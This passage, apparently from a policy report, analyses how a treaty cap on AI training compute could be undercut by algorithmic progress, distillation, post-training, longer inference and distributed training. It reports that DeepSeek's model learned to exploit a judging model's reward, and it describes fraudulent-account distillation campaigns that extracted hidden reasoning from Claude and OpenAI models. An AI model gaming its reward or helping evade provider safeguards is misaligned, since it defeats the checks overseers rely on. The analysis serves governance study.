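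Developers have also learned to divide their compute better. An influential 2020 paper advised them to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 other researchers found that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that this correction alone cut the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four.

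Training data has improved too. OpenAI trained GPT-2 mostly on about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by 2025 open datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers trained separate models to predict which text would be most useful.

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by estimating how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. If the old method needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the new one needs 10^24, the new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of three. The comparison requires a fixed measure of capability, and none is ideal. Prediction error is precise but a poor guide to what a model can do, while developers can tune their models to do well on exam-style benchmarks. Training old designs at modern scale would also be very expensive,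 so most estimates rely on whatever models developers have released.

### Four estimates of the yearly gain

Ho and colleagues produced the usual starting point. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known prediction errors on standard collections of text, then fitted a scaling law that lets methods improve over time:

error ≈ E + A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. E is again the error that training can't remove, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The rates p and q describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add, and a given amount of compute becomes e^(p+q) times as effective each year.

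"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared about 90 versions of its formula and found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, which people usually round to three. The estimate covers only pretraining.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses newer models and a simpler method. Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI researchers who drafted the proposed treaty, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, Scher selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them to estimate how quickly the compute requirement fell. The median estimate was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average that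 gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year. However, the newer model writes many more tokens before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run.

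In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho compares the earlier estimates and puts efficiency gains at about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho says this guess might change from one day to the next.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues experimented on a small modern transformer. They replaced its parts with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the gains implied that the modern transformer was 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. The researchers then trained models of several sizes and extrapolated to the much larger runs of 2023. They estimated that efficiency had grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year since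 2012.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly gain | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012 to 2023, pretraining only | About 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× (95%) |
| Scher | Benchmark scores, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60×, with an overall guess of 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI | Review of earlier estimates, all training | About 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | About 2.1× | No overall interval |

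Barnett's *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3x to 60x per year. This range comes from the first three of these sources, so it isn't additional evidence.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The two lowest estimates leave out post-training, which has improved a great deal since 2023. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. Part of that gain comes from using more compute to answer questions, not from more efficient training. But a cap on training doesn't limit inference, so this part of the gain helps developers get around the cap just as much.

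The high estimates also measure a different kind of progress, which Scher calls catch-up. This is how quickly developers become able to reproduce an existing capability with much less compute than it first took. Later developers know the capability is possible, may have read how the first developer achieved it, and can train on text written by the first developer's model. Progress at the frontier, where developers lack these advantages, may be considerably slower.

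Estimates from a handful of models are also very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives an efficiency improvement of about 240 million-fold a year (5^12), but xAI probably just used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI did. A critic similarly objected that the 60-fold figure depended on two models that used compute inefficiently, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold.

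The statistical approach relies on Ho's 2024 formula, which wrongly assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, the formula can attribute an improvement to the wrong cause. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, argued that the true rate of efficiency improvement could be as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal."

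The relevant rate depends on the cap's purpose. If governments want to stop more developers from building models as capable as today's, the catch-up rate applies. If they want to prevent a capability that no model has yet, as the Scher draft does, 60-fold is probably much too fast, because developers have no stronger model to copy. A rate between 3-fold and 10-fold seems more reasonable, though nobody should be very confident in it.

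### From a yearly gain to a number of years

Suppose a dangerous model would take C operations to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, the model takes C / g^t operations. Setting that equal to the cap gives the time until someone can train the model legally:

years until a cap is undercut = ln(compute now needed / cap) / ln(yearly gain)

For a model that would now need 10^27 FLOP and a cap of 10^24, efficiency has to improve a thousandfold.

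| Yearly gain | Years until the cap is undercut |
|---|---|
| 1.5× (if limits on research slowed progress this much) | 17 |
| 2.1× | 9.3 |
| 3× | 6.3 |
| 10× | 3.0 |
| 20× | 2.3 |
| 60× | 1.7 |

Lowering the cap adds little time. A cap ten times lower would last 2.1 years longer if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and only one year longer if it grows tenfold. Slowing the yearly gain from 3 to 1.5 times would add more than ten years. For the same reason, it matters slightly less that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. If it needs 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^27, the cap lasts about two years longer at a yearly gain of 3 times, or one year longer at 10 times. But if it needs only 10^25, a tenfold yearly gain would let developers train it under the cap after one year.

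The formula makes the big assumption that the yearly gain stays constant. Efficiency can't improve forever, and nobody knows how near the limit is. A completely new kind of AI could also undercut the cap all at once.

More efficient training weakens a compute cap because developers need less compute to train an equally capable model. Better simulation doesn't weaken a nuclear test ban in the same way, because weapons laboratories still depend on data from their old tests. More efficient training also helps newcomers, since anyone with enough chips can use a published training method.

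### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found a reason to expect slower efficiency gains under a cap. In the simple scaling law, the removable part of the error is a / C^b, where C is the compute. Some improvements lower a, which saves the same proportion of compute on every run. Others raise b, and the saving then grows with the size of the run, so a cap limits it. Suppose two methods do equally well at 10^15 FLOP, but b is 0.05 for the old one and 0.06 for the new one. The old method needs ten times as much compute to match the new one's result at 10^20 FLOP, and a hundred times as much to match its result at 10^25.

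The transformer seems to help more at larger scale. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The extrapolated figure is 352 times at about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of the larger runs of 2023. The better division of compute between parameters and data also helps more at larger scale. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total improvement the researchers reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

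On this account, much of the progress in algorithmic efficiency came from a few inventions that yielded larger gains as developers built bigger models, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. Large developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while people working at 10^16 FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold in a decade, less than they gained from better chips. If a cap stopped runs from growing, this source of improvement would end.

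Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the argument to the Scher draft. Using slightly different figures for the same experiments, it estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while training runs were growing, but would have doubled only every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, a thousandfold improvement would take almost 11 years instead of about 6. Even that rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, which developers can't repeat. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than its designers thought and that they have less need to restrict research.

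This result warrants caution, partly because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the researchers extrapolated from runs of at most about 10^18 FLOP to runs thousands of times larger. They also did not experiment with data. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared models and datasets from 2019 with more recent ones, and Dwarkesh Podcast reported that most of the progress in pretraining had come from data. Better data may be especially useful to a developer under a cap. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped small runs but hurt sufficiently large ones.

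*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and attributes the drop to algorithmic progress. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a small, fixed target, and the switch to transformers doesn't explain it, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Some of the gain may come from using chips more fully, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations and so wouldn't help anyone stay under a compute cap. Even so, the drop is hard to reconcile with the view that efficiency improves little unless training runs grow. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute barely grew.

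A cap of 10^24 FLOP would still allow nearly 80 times as much compute as the 2023 runs in the Gundlach reconstruction. Developers would keep the full benefit of the transformer at that scale and lose only the further benefit of growing larger. The scale findings are a good reason to expect a smaller yearly gain under a cap, perhaps closer to 2x than 3x for pretraining, but they don't justify expecting almost none.

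### Whether a cap would slow research

A cap might also slow progress by making it harder to discover better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used and, for each one, adds up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Most of the 36 innovations Barnett studied took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Barnett estimated that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if each research team had been limited to the compute used to train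 GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

Those limits are much stricter than the one in the Scher draft, which would let researchers run any number of experiments below 10^24 FLOP each, though the larger of these would need approval.

The study may understate or overstate how much compute algorithmic innovations require. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale. It also misses the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, and all of post-training. But researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to conserve it, and many could probably have managed with less. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that the typical figure will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Caps at that level might then begin to slow research.

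Some good evidence also supports the view that large experiments are essential. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An idea can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. Reinforcement learning, for example, can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds, so training GPT-2 to reason this way would probably have been a waste of time, although the same idea later greatly improved much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suspect that limits on compute would stop researchers from finding some improvements as well as from benefiting from them.

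But a developer can undercut a cap with a method that works at 10^24 FLOP, even if it doesn't know what works at 10^27, and the cap lets it test methods at the smaller size. Large experiments are essential for building larger models, which the cap already forbids, but they matter much less for getting more out of a permitted run. A cap would probably lead researchers to concentrate on the improvements that weaken it. Barnett also raises this possibility, noting that scarce compute could encourage methods that need less of it both to develop and to use.

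### AI systems as researchers

AI models can already do part of this research themselves. Asking a model to propose a better training method, write the code and analyze a small trial mostly requires inference (running the model), which a cap on training allows. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference, and that limits aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective. A cap might even encourage this, since companies could no longer use their expensive chips for large training runs.

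Algorithmic progress could speed itself up, because better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen with a fixed number of human researchers and fixed training compute, which is roughly the situation under a cap. Progress accelerates if a 1 percent rise in efficiency increases the amount of new improvement by more than 1 percent. If the increase is less than 1 percent, the yearly gain shrinks over time and a cap lasts longer than the simple formula predicts.

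They estimate that progress would accelerate only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That figure is very uncertain, and they see plenty of evidence that the effect is growing. They also list possible limits on it, including a shortage of chips for experiments and tasks that still need human judgment. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow such a process but not stop it.

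Even if progress never accelerates by itself, help from AI could reduce how long a cap lasts. Cunningham and colleagues report that surveys and benchmarks suggest AI systems are increasingly useful for finding better algorithms. Their 9 percent figure measures research productivity, so it can't be converted directly into a yearly efficiency gain. But if AI help doubled the pace of efficiency gains, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the cap in the example would last about three years instead of six.

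A low cap would at least delay the feedback. Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as the Scher draft allows, so the first new models under the cap would be much weaker than existing ones. A newly trained model would take more than five and a half years to match Grok 4 if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or 2.7 years if it rose tenfold each year. Until then, the best models for AI research would be those that existed when the cap began. Developers could keep using them to find improvements at the pace already reached, but the improvements wouldn't produce a better model for AI research unless developers found a way to apply them to the old models.

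## Checking what existing models can yield

A ban on large training runs would leave developers with every model they had already trained. The three main ways to get more out of an existing model are to use its outputs to train another model, to train it further, and to let it work longer on each problem.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made DeepSeek-V3, has published unusually full figures on all of these, which give a rough idea of the compute involved. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company turned V3's base model into R1, a reasoning model whose weights it released in January 2025.

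| What DeepSeek did | Approximate compute |
|---|---|
| Pretrained V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Turned V3's base model into R1 | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Trained a smaller model on R1's answers | 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Answered one contest problem with R1 | 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP |

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns at each step only which token came next in the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly at Apple, studies a form of distillation in which the student learns the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. After "She poured the," the text might continue with "tea." The teacher might assign 40 percent to "tea," 30 percent to "coffee" and almost nothing to "piano," which gives the student much more information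 than the one word in the text.

Anyone can read these probabilities from an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model usually see only its written answers. They can still collect those answers and fine-tune a student on them. DeepSeek did this with its own model, assembling about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of them were worked solutions to reasoning problems from an unfinished version of R1, and DeepSeek kept only solutions that reached the right answer. It then fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the examples.

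DeepSeek also tested whether a student model could have learned as much without a teacher. It trained one of the same Alibaba base models, with 32 billion parameters, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single try.

| Model | Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
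|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion base, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Same base, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model beat the model trained with reinforcement learning on every test, and in mathematics and programming its scores were closer to its teacher's than to the other model's. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. By the usual formula, this took only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is a five-hundredth of the cap in the Scher draft and well below the level at which inspectors would start monitoring. Sixteen H100 chips could do it in a few days. The reinforcement learning run needed about 5 million attempts, at 512 per step.

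These costs leave out the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues included it, in a calculation that simplifies to:

compute ≈ 6 × S × T + 2 × P × T + 6 × P × U

The student has S parameters and trains on T tokens. The teacher has P parameters and trained on U tokens. The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher to produce the outputs the student learns from, and training the teacher.

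Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, is used to train a student model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and running the teacher takes 4 × 10^22. Training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10^24, about 96 percent of the total. The Scher draft would permit training the student, with approval, but not training the teacher.

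Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation is worthwhile. If the teacher must first be trained and has no other use, ordinary training always produces a better model for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up.

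Distillation therefore saves compute mainly because someone has already used that compute to train the teacher model. A cap that leaves old models running lets developers carry some of the benefit of past training runs into new models. A rule that counts synthetic data, as the EU's does, would add the compute used to run the teacher to the student's total, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

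### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Busbridge and colleagues found that as they improved the teacher, the student improved at first but eventually got worse, an effect they call the capacity gap. A student that is too small, or that trains on too little data, can't imitate a very strong teacher well and would do better with a weaker one. A developer who can train only modest students would therefore get limited benefit from access to the best model in the world.

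Yet some students in the same experiments had a lower prediction error than their teachers, so a teacher's level doesn't strictly limit its student's, at least for small models and on this measure. Ordinary training with enough data and compute did at least as well, so the result doesn't show that distillation can raise capability indefinitely.

A developer can also check the teacher's answers and keep only the correct ones, so that the student learns from better work than the teacher typically produces. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems on an average try, but given 64 tries at each problem, it solved 90 percent of them at least once. DeepSeek filtered its own model's answers this way when it made R1. The developer can then train the student further with reinforcement learning, a step DeepSeek skipped for its distilled models although it expected substantial gains. The student can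 also learn from several teachers with different strengths.

All of this is much easier where someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. A computer can check the answer to a contest problem or run a program against a set of tests. It's harder to check a business strategy or a theory of history, so a student model will probably pick up its teacher's mistakes there along with its skills. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

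### Distillation of American models

American companies say that their Chinese rivals already distill their models on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, the companies asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, and in others they asked it to grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

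OpenAI has made similar accusations. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published that September, describes an attempt, first noticed in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which is valuable because it shows a student model how to reach an answer. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

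The US government supports the companies' general claim. A joint advisory from September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six Chinese developers, calls distillation the core of their strategy, and says it has made their development much faster and cheaper. The details need some caution, because the advisory says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after that period.

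The accusers also have an interest in the matter, since they compete with these companies and Anthropic supports restrictions on selling them chips. But even if every accusation is true, distillation on this scale doesn't replace pretraining. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were as long as DeepSeek's own examples, they would come to about 70 billion tokens, roughly half a percent of V3's pretraining data. A company would use them to improve a base model it had trained or downloaded.

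Anthropic argues that distillation at scale still requires advanced chips, so limiting access to chips limits distillation too. This is true of training the base model and of large reinforcement learning runs, but much less so of the copying itself. One pass through those 70 billion tokens with a model of V3's size would take about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which a hundred H100s could do in about four days. Under the Scher draft, inspectors would have to approve the run, but it would be well below the draft's limit for post-training.

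### Training the same base further

DeepSeek built R1 and the standard version of V3 on the same base model, so comparing them shows how much post-training can add. On AIME 2024, V3 solved 39.2 percent of the problems and R1 solved 79.8 percent. In programming contests on the site Codeforces, V3 did better than about 59 percent of human competitors and R1 better than 96 percent.

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from the base model. For each problem, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts, and a program scored them. The training method then compared each attempt with the others:

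advantage = (score of this attempt − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and each right answer scores one point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's solutions, after some rewriting, as starting material for R1.

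DeepSeek says this work cost $294,000 in rented chips, including $202,000 for R1-Zero. The total is about 5 percent of the $5.6 million it quoted for training V3. NSA, CISA and FBI call the V3 figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data taken from American models, but it should still be a fair guide to the computation. If DeepSeek got the same computation per dollar in both projects, making R1 took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, of which R1-Zero took about 1.2 × 10^23. The Scher draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for a post-training run is therefore close to the size of the R1-Zero run, which made R1 possible.

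The same method shows roughly where the gains stop. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has about a 15 percent chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right (1 − 0.99^16). If it succeeds once in a thousand, the chance is 1.6 percent. So reinforcement learning can greatly improve a skill the base model has weakly, but makes slow progress on one it almost entirely lacks.

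DeepSeek ran into this problem early on, when it tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Larger base models did improve. Size isn't the only thing that matters, though. A different 7-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own post-trained version.

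The gains were also uneven across subjects. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1 percent and V3 24.9. On a set of real software problems, the score rose only from 42.0 to 49.2. Practice at solving problems doesn't supply many new facts, and some tasks are difficult to score automatically. When DeepSeek used another model to judge how helpful the answers were, too much training taught its model to exploit the judge's scoring, so the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

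OpenAI's experience suggests that post-training can matter more than a bigger base model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute because OpenAI heavily post-trained a smaller model. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute for a large model and 10 for a small one. At the old ratio of one unit of post-training to a hundred of pretraining, post-training the small model would take 0.1 units. A company could raise that a hundredfold, to 10 units, and still use only 20 in total, about a fifth of what the large model would take.

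This was partly a one-time gain. If post-training grows tenfold every four months, it catches up with pretraining in eight months, and after that it can grow only as fast as the company's supply of chips. A developer that has already done a lot of post-training on a model may have much less left to gain than DeepSeek had with V3.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much more capable further training could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, the areas where they most feared misuse. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. Gpt-oss was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other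 open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance on them.

This is useful evidence that a determined team can't raise every model to any level it wants by post-training. But OpenAI had already done extensive post-training on gpt-oss, so gpt-oss was harder to improve than V3's base model. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release. The study could use only the methods of 2025, whereas anyone who downloaded the weights can also apply methods found since.

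### Running a model for longer

Users can also get better answers from a model without changing its weights. A reasoning model writes out its work before it answers, so it can break a problem into steps, check them and start again after a mistake. On problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8 percent of the problems. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason this way, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7 percent. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

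A simpler method is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. With 64 answers to each problem, R1's score on AIME 2024 rose from 79.8 to 86.7 percent. The 32-billion-parameter student reached 83.3 percent this way, higher than R1's score with a single answer. GPT-4o improved only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent.

Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If a model usually makes the same mistake, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. R1 failed to solve three of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in any of 64 attempts, so no way of choosing among those attempts could have produced a right answer to those three. The share of problems it never solved would be larger on a harder set.

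Repeated attempts help much more when a computer can check which ones succeed. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, and more than 99 percent in 500. This could work for finding a flaw in a program, because the computer can test whether each attack succeeds. An evaluator who gave such a model only a few tries might think it was harmless.

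This kind of improvement takes very little compute next to training. By the usual estimate of two operations per active parameter for each token, one of R1's contest answers takes about 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP. Pretraining V3 took enough compute for about 5 billion such answers. The compute adds up if a company runs thousands of copies on long projects, but a single user can make many attempts at a hard question without using much.

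A rule that counts only training misses these gains, as Caputo warned. Caputo used the term "pretraining frontier" for the most capability that developers could get from pretraining with the resources available, and expected that once they reached it, more companies would be able to compete and would try a wider range of methods, making them harder to regulate. Caputo's suggestion that developers might already be near that limit was premature, since they have gone on to much larger runs. But a compute cap would create such a frontier by law, giving developers a strong reason to look for progress elsewhere.

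Barnett's partial reply is that if a model becomes dangerous only when someone runs it with a great deal of compute, then only people with large clusters of chips can make it dangerous, and those clusters would already be monitored under a treaty. This seems right for some dangers, such as running thousands of AI researchers at once, but less so for a task that needs a few hundred attempts by one model. In either case, governments would have to monitor what people do with their models, which the Scher draft is meant to avoid.

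Developers can also train models on the results of longer inference. DeepSeek produced its 600,000 worked solutions by running a model many times and keeping the correct answers. Training on such solutions lets a model solve, on a typical try, problems it previously solved only occasionally. A developer under a cap could repeat this cycle, using most of the compute for inference and relatively little to change the weights. Each round would improve the model only in areas where someone can check the answers, and the gains would probably shrink as the model ran out of problems it could solve only sometimes. Nobody knows how much a developer could improve the strongest current models this way.

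### The models a ban would leave behind

Anyone can use many of these methods, because companies have released the weights of very capable models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (December 2026) estimated that the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The estimate relies on benchmark scores, and the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

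If a ban began now, everyone would start with models about as good as the public frontier of a few months ago. A three-month gap is small, amounting to a factor of two or three in effective compute if training compute grows about fivefold a year, as it has in the past, and algorithmic efficiency improves three- to tenfold a year. Good fine-tuning and prompting can add more than that, although the owners of closed models can use the same methods.

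Distillation may be one reason the gap is so small. According to the three security agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the current model. Under a ban, companies could still sell access to closed models and rivals could still train on the outputs, so the gap would probably shrink further. But closed models would no longer improve through larger pretraining runs, so their imitators would have much less to catch up with. A ban would therefore still slow the spread of new capabilities, even if it did nothing about existing ones.

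The Scher draft accepts this starting point. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the larger version of gpt-oss about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the proposed cap, so nobody could legally train new models on the same scale, though people could keep using these two.

How much this weakens a cap depends on how dangerous existing models could become. If today's open-weight models are far from being able to do serious harm or automate AI research, the methods described here might bring them closer without getting them there. If they are already close, a cap on new training comes too late to keep them from reaching that point. The OpenAI study supported the view that one model was still far off in 2025, but it provides little evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much stronger.

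### Compared with substitutes for nuclear tests

Distillation and fine-tuning depend on earlier training runs much as weapon simulations depend on data from old nuclear tests, so someone had to take the restricted step before anyone could use the substitute. Distilling another developer's model is also like receiving a tested weapon design, since the recipient benefits from work that others have done. A country with no models of its own and no access to anyone else's would therefore gain nothing from these methods.

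However, weapons laboratories mainly simulate designs close to those they have tested, and they become less confident in the results as the designs differ more. Post-training, by contrast, can make a model much more capable than any its developer had before. R1 solved twice as many contest problems as V3, and GPT-5 did better than a model trained with more compute. Post-training can therefore extend capability as well as preserve it, though how far depends on the base model.

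Newcomers are also in a much better position in AI than in nuclear weapons. A state without test data has little to check its weapon simulations against, but anyone can download an open-weight model and start improving it with a few chips.

Developers can also run a distilled or fine-tuned model on thousands of problems the same day they make it, discard it if it performs poorly and try again. A cap on training would still allow this trial and error, but a weapon designer who relies on simulation can't find out whether a modified warhead works as predicted without breaking the test ban.

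## Checking whether a run can be split across many sites

Distillation, fine-tuning and longer inference let a developer avoid a large training run. Distributed training instead spreads the large run over several sites joined by ordinary network links. This could undermine a compute cap, because most enforcement plans assume that a large run needs a large cluster of tightly linked chips that governments can find and watch.

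### Why the chips normally sit together

A frontier run is far too much work for one chip. Developers most commonly divide it among many groups of chips, each of which holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After each batch, every group calculates a proposed adjustment to each weight. The groups must then average these adjustments, called gradients, and all make the same change before they can start the next step.

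The chips have to exchange a lot of data. They update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second and links between servers carry tens, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). The chips also have to wait for each other, so one broken chip can stop thousands. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days.

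Home internet connections are far too slow for this kind of training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion total parameters, trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange of data would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last roughly 5,000 years.

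### Many local steps, few exchanges

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a way around this in 2023. They named it DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training, and it works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, often 30 to 100, using fast links only within the site.
3. Each site compares its new weights with the ones it started from and sends the difference to the others.
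4. The sites average the differences, use the average to update the shared weights, and begin again.

With M sites, the update is:

average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (old shared weights − that site's new weights)

new shared weights = old shared weights − step size × average change

In practice the last step also includes momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates.

With DiLoCo, the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and their average may be worse than a model trained the ordinary way, with its chips synchronized at every step. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on quality by training models of different sizes both ways on the same amount of text, with 30 local steps between exchanges. The table shows how much higher or lower the prediction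 error was with DiLoCo.

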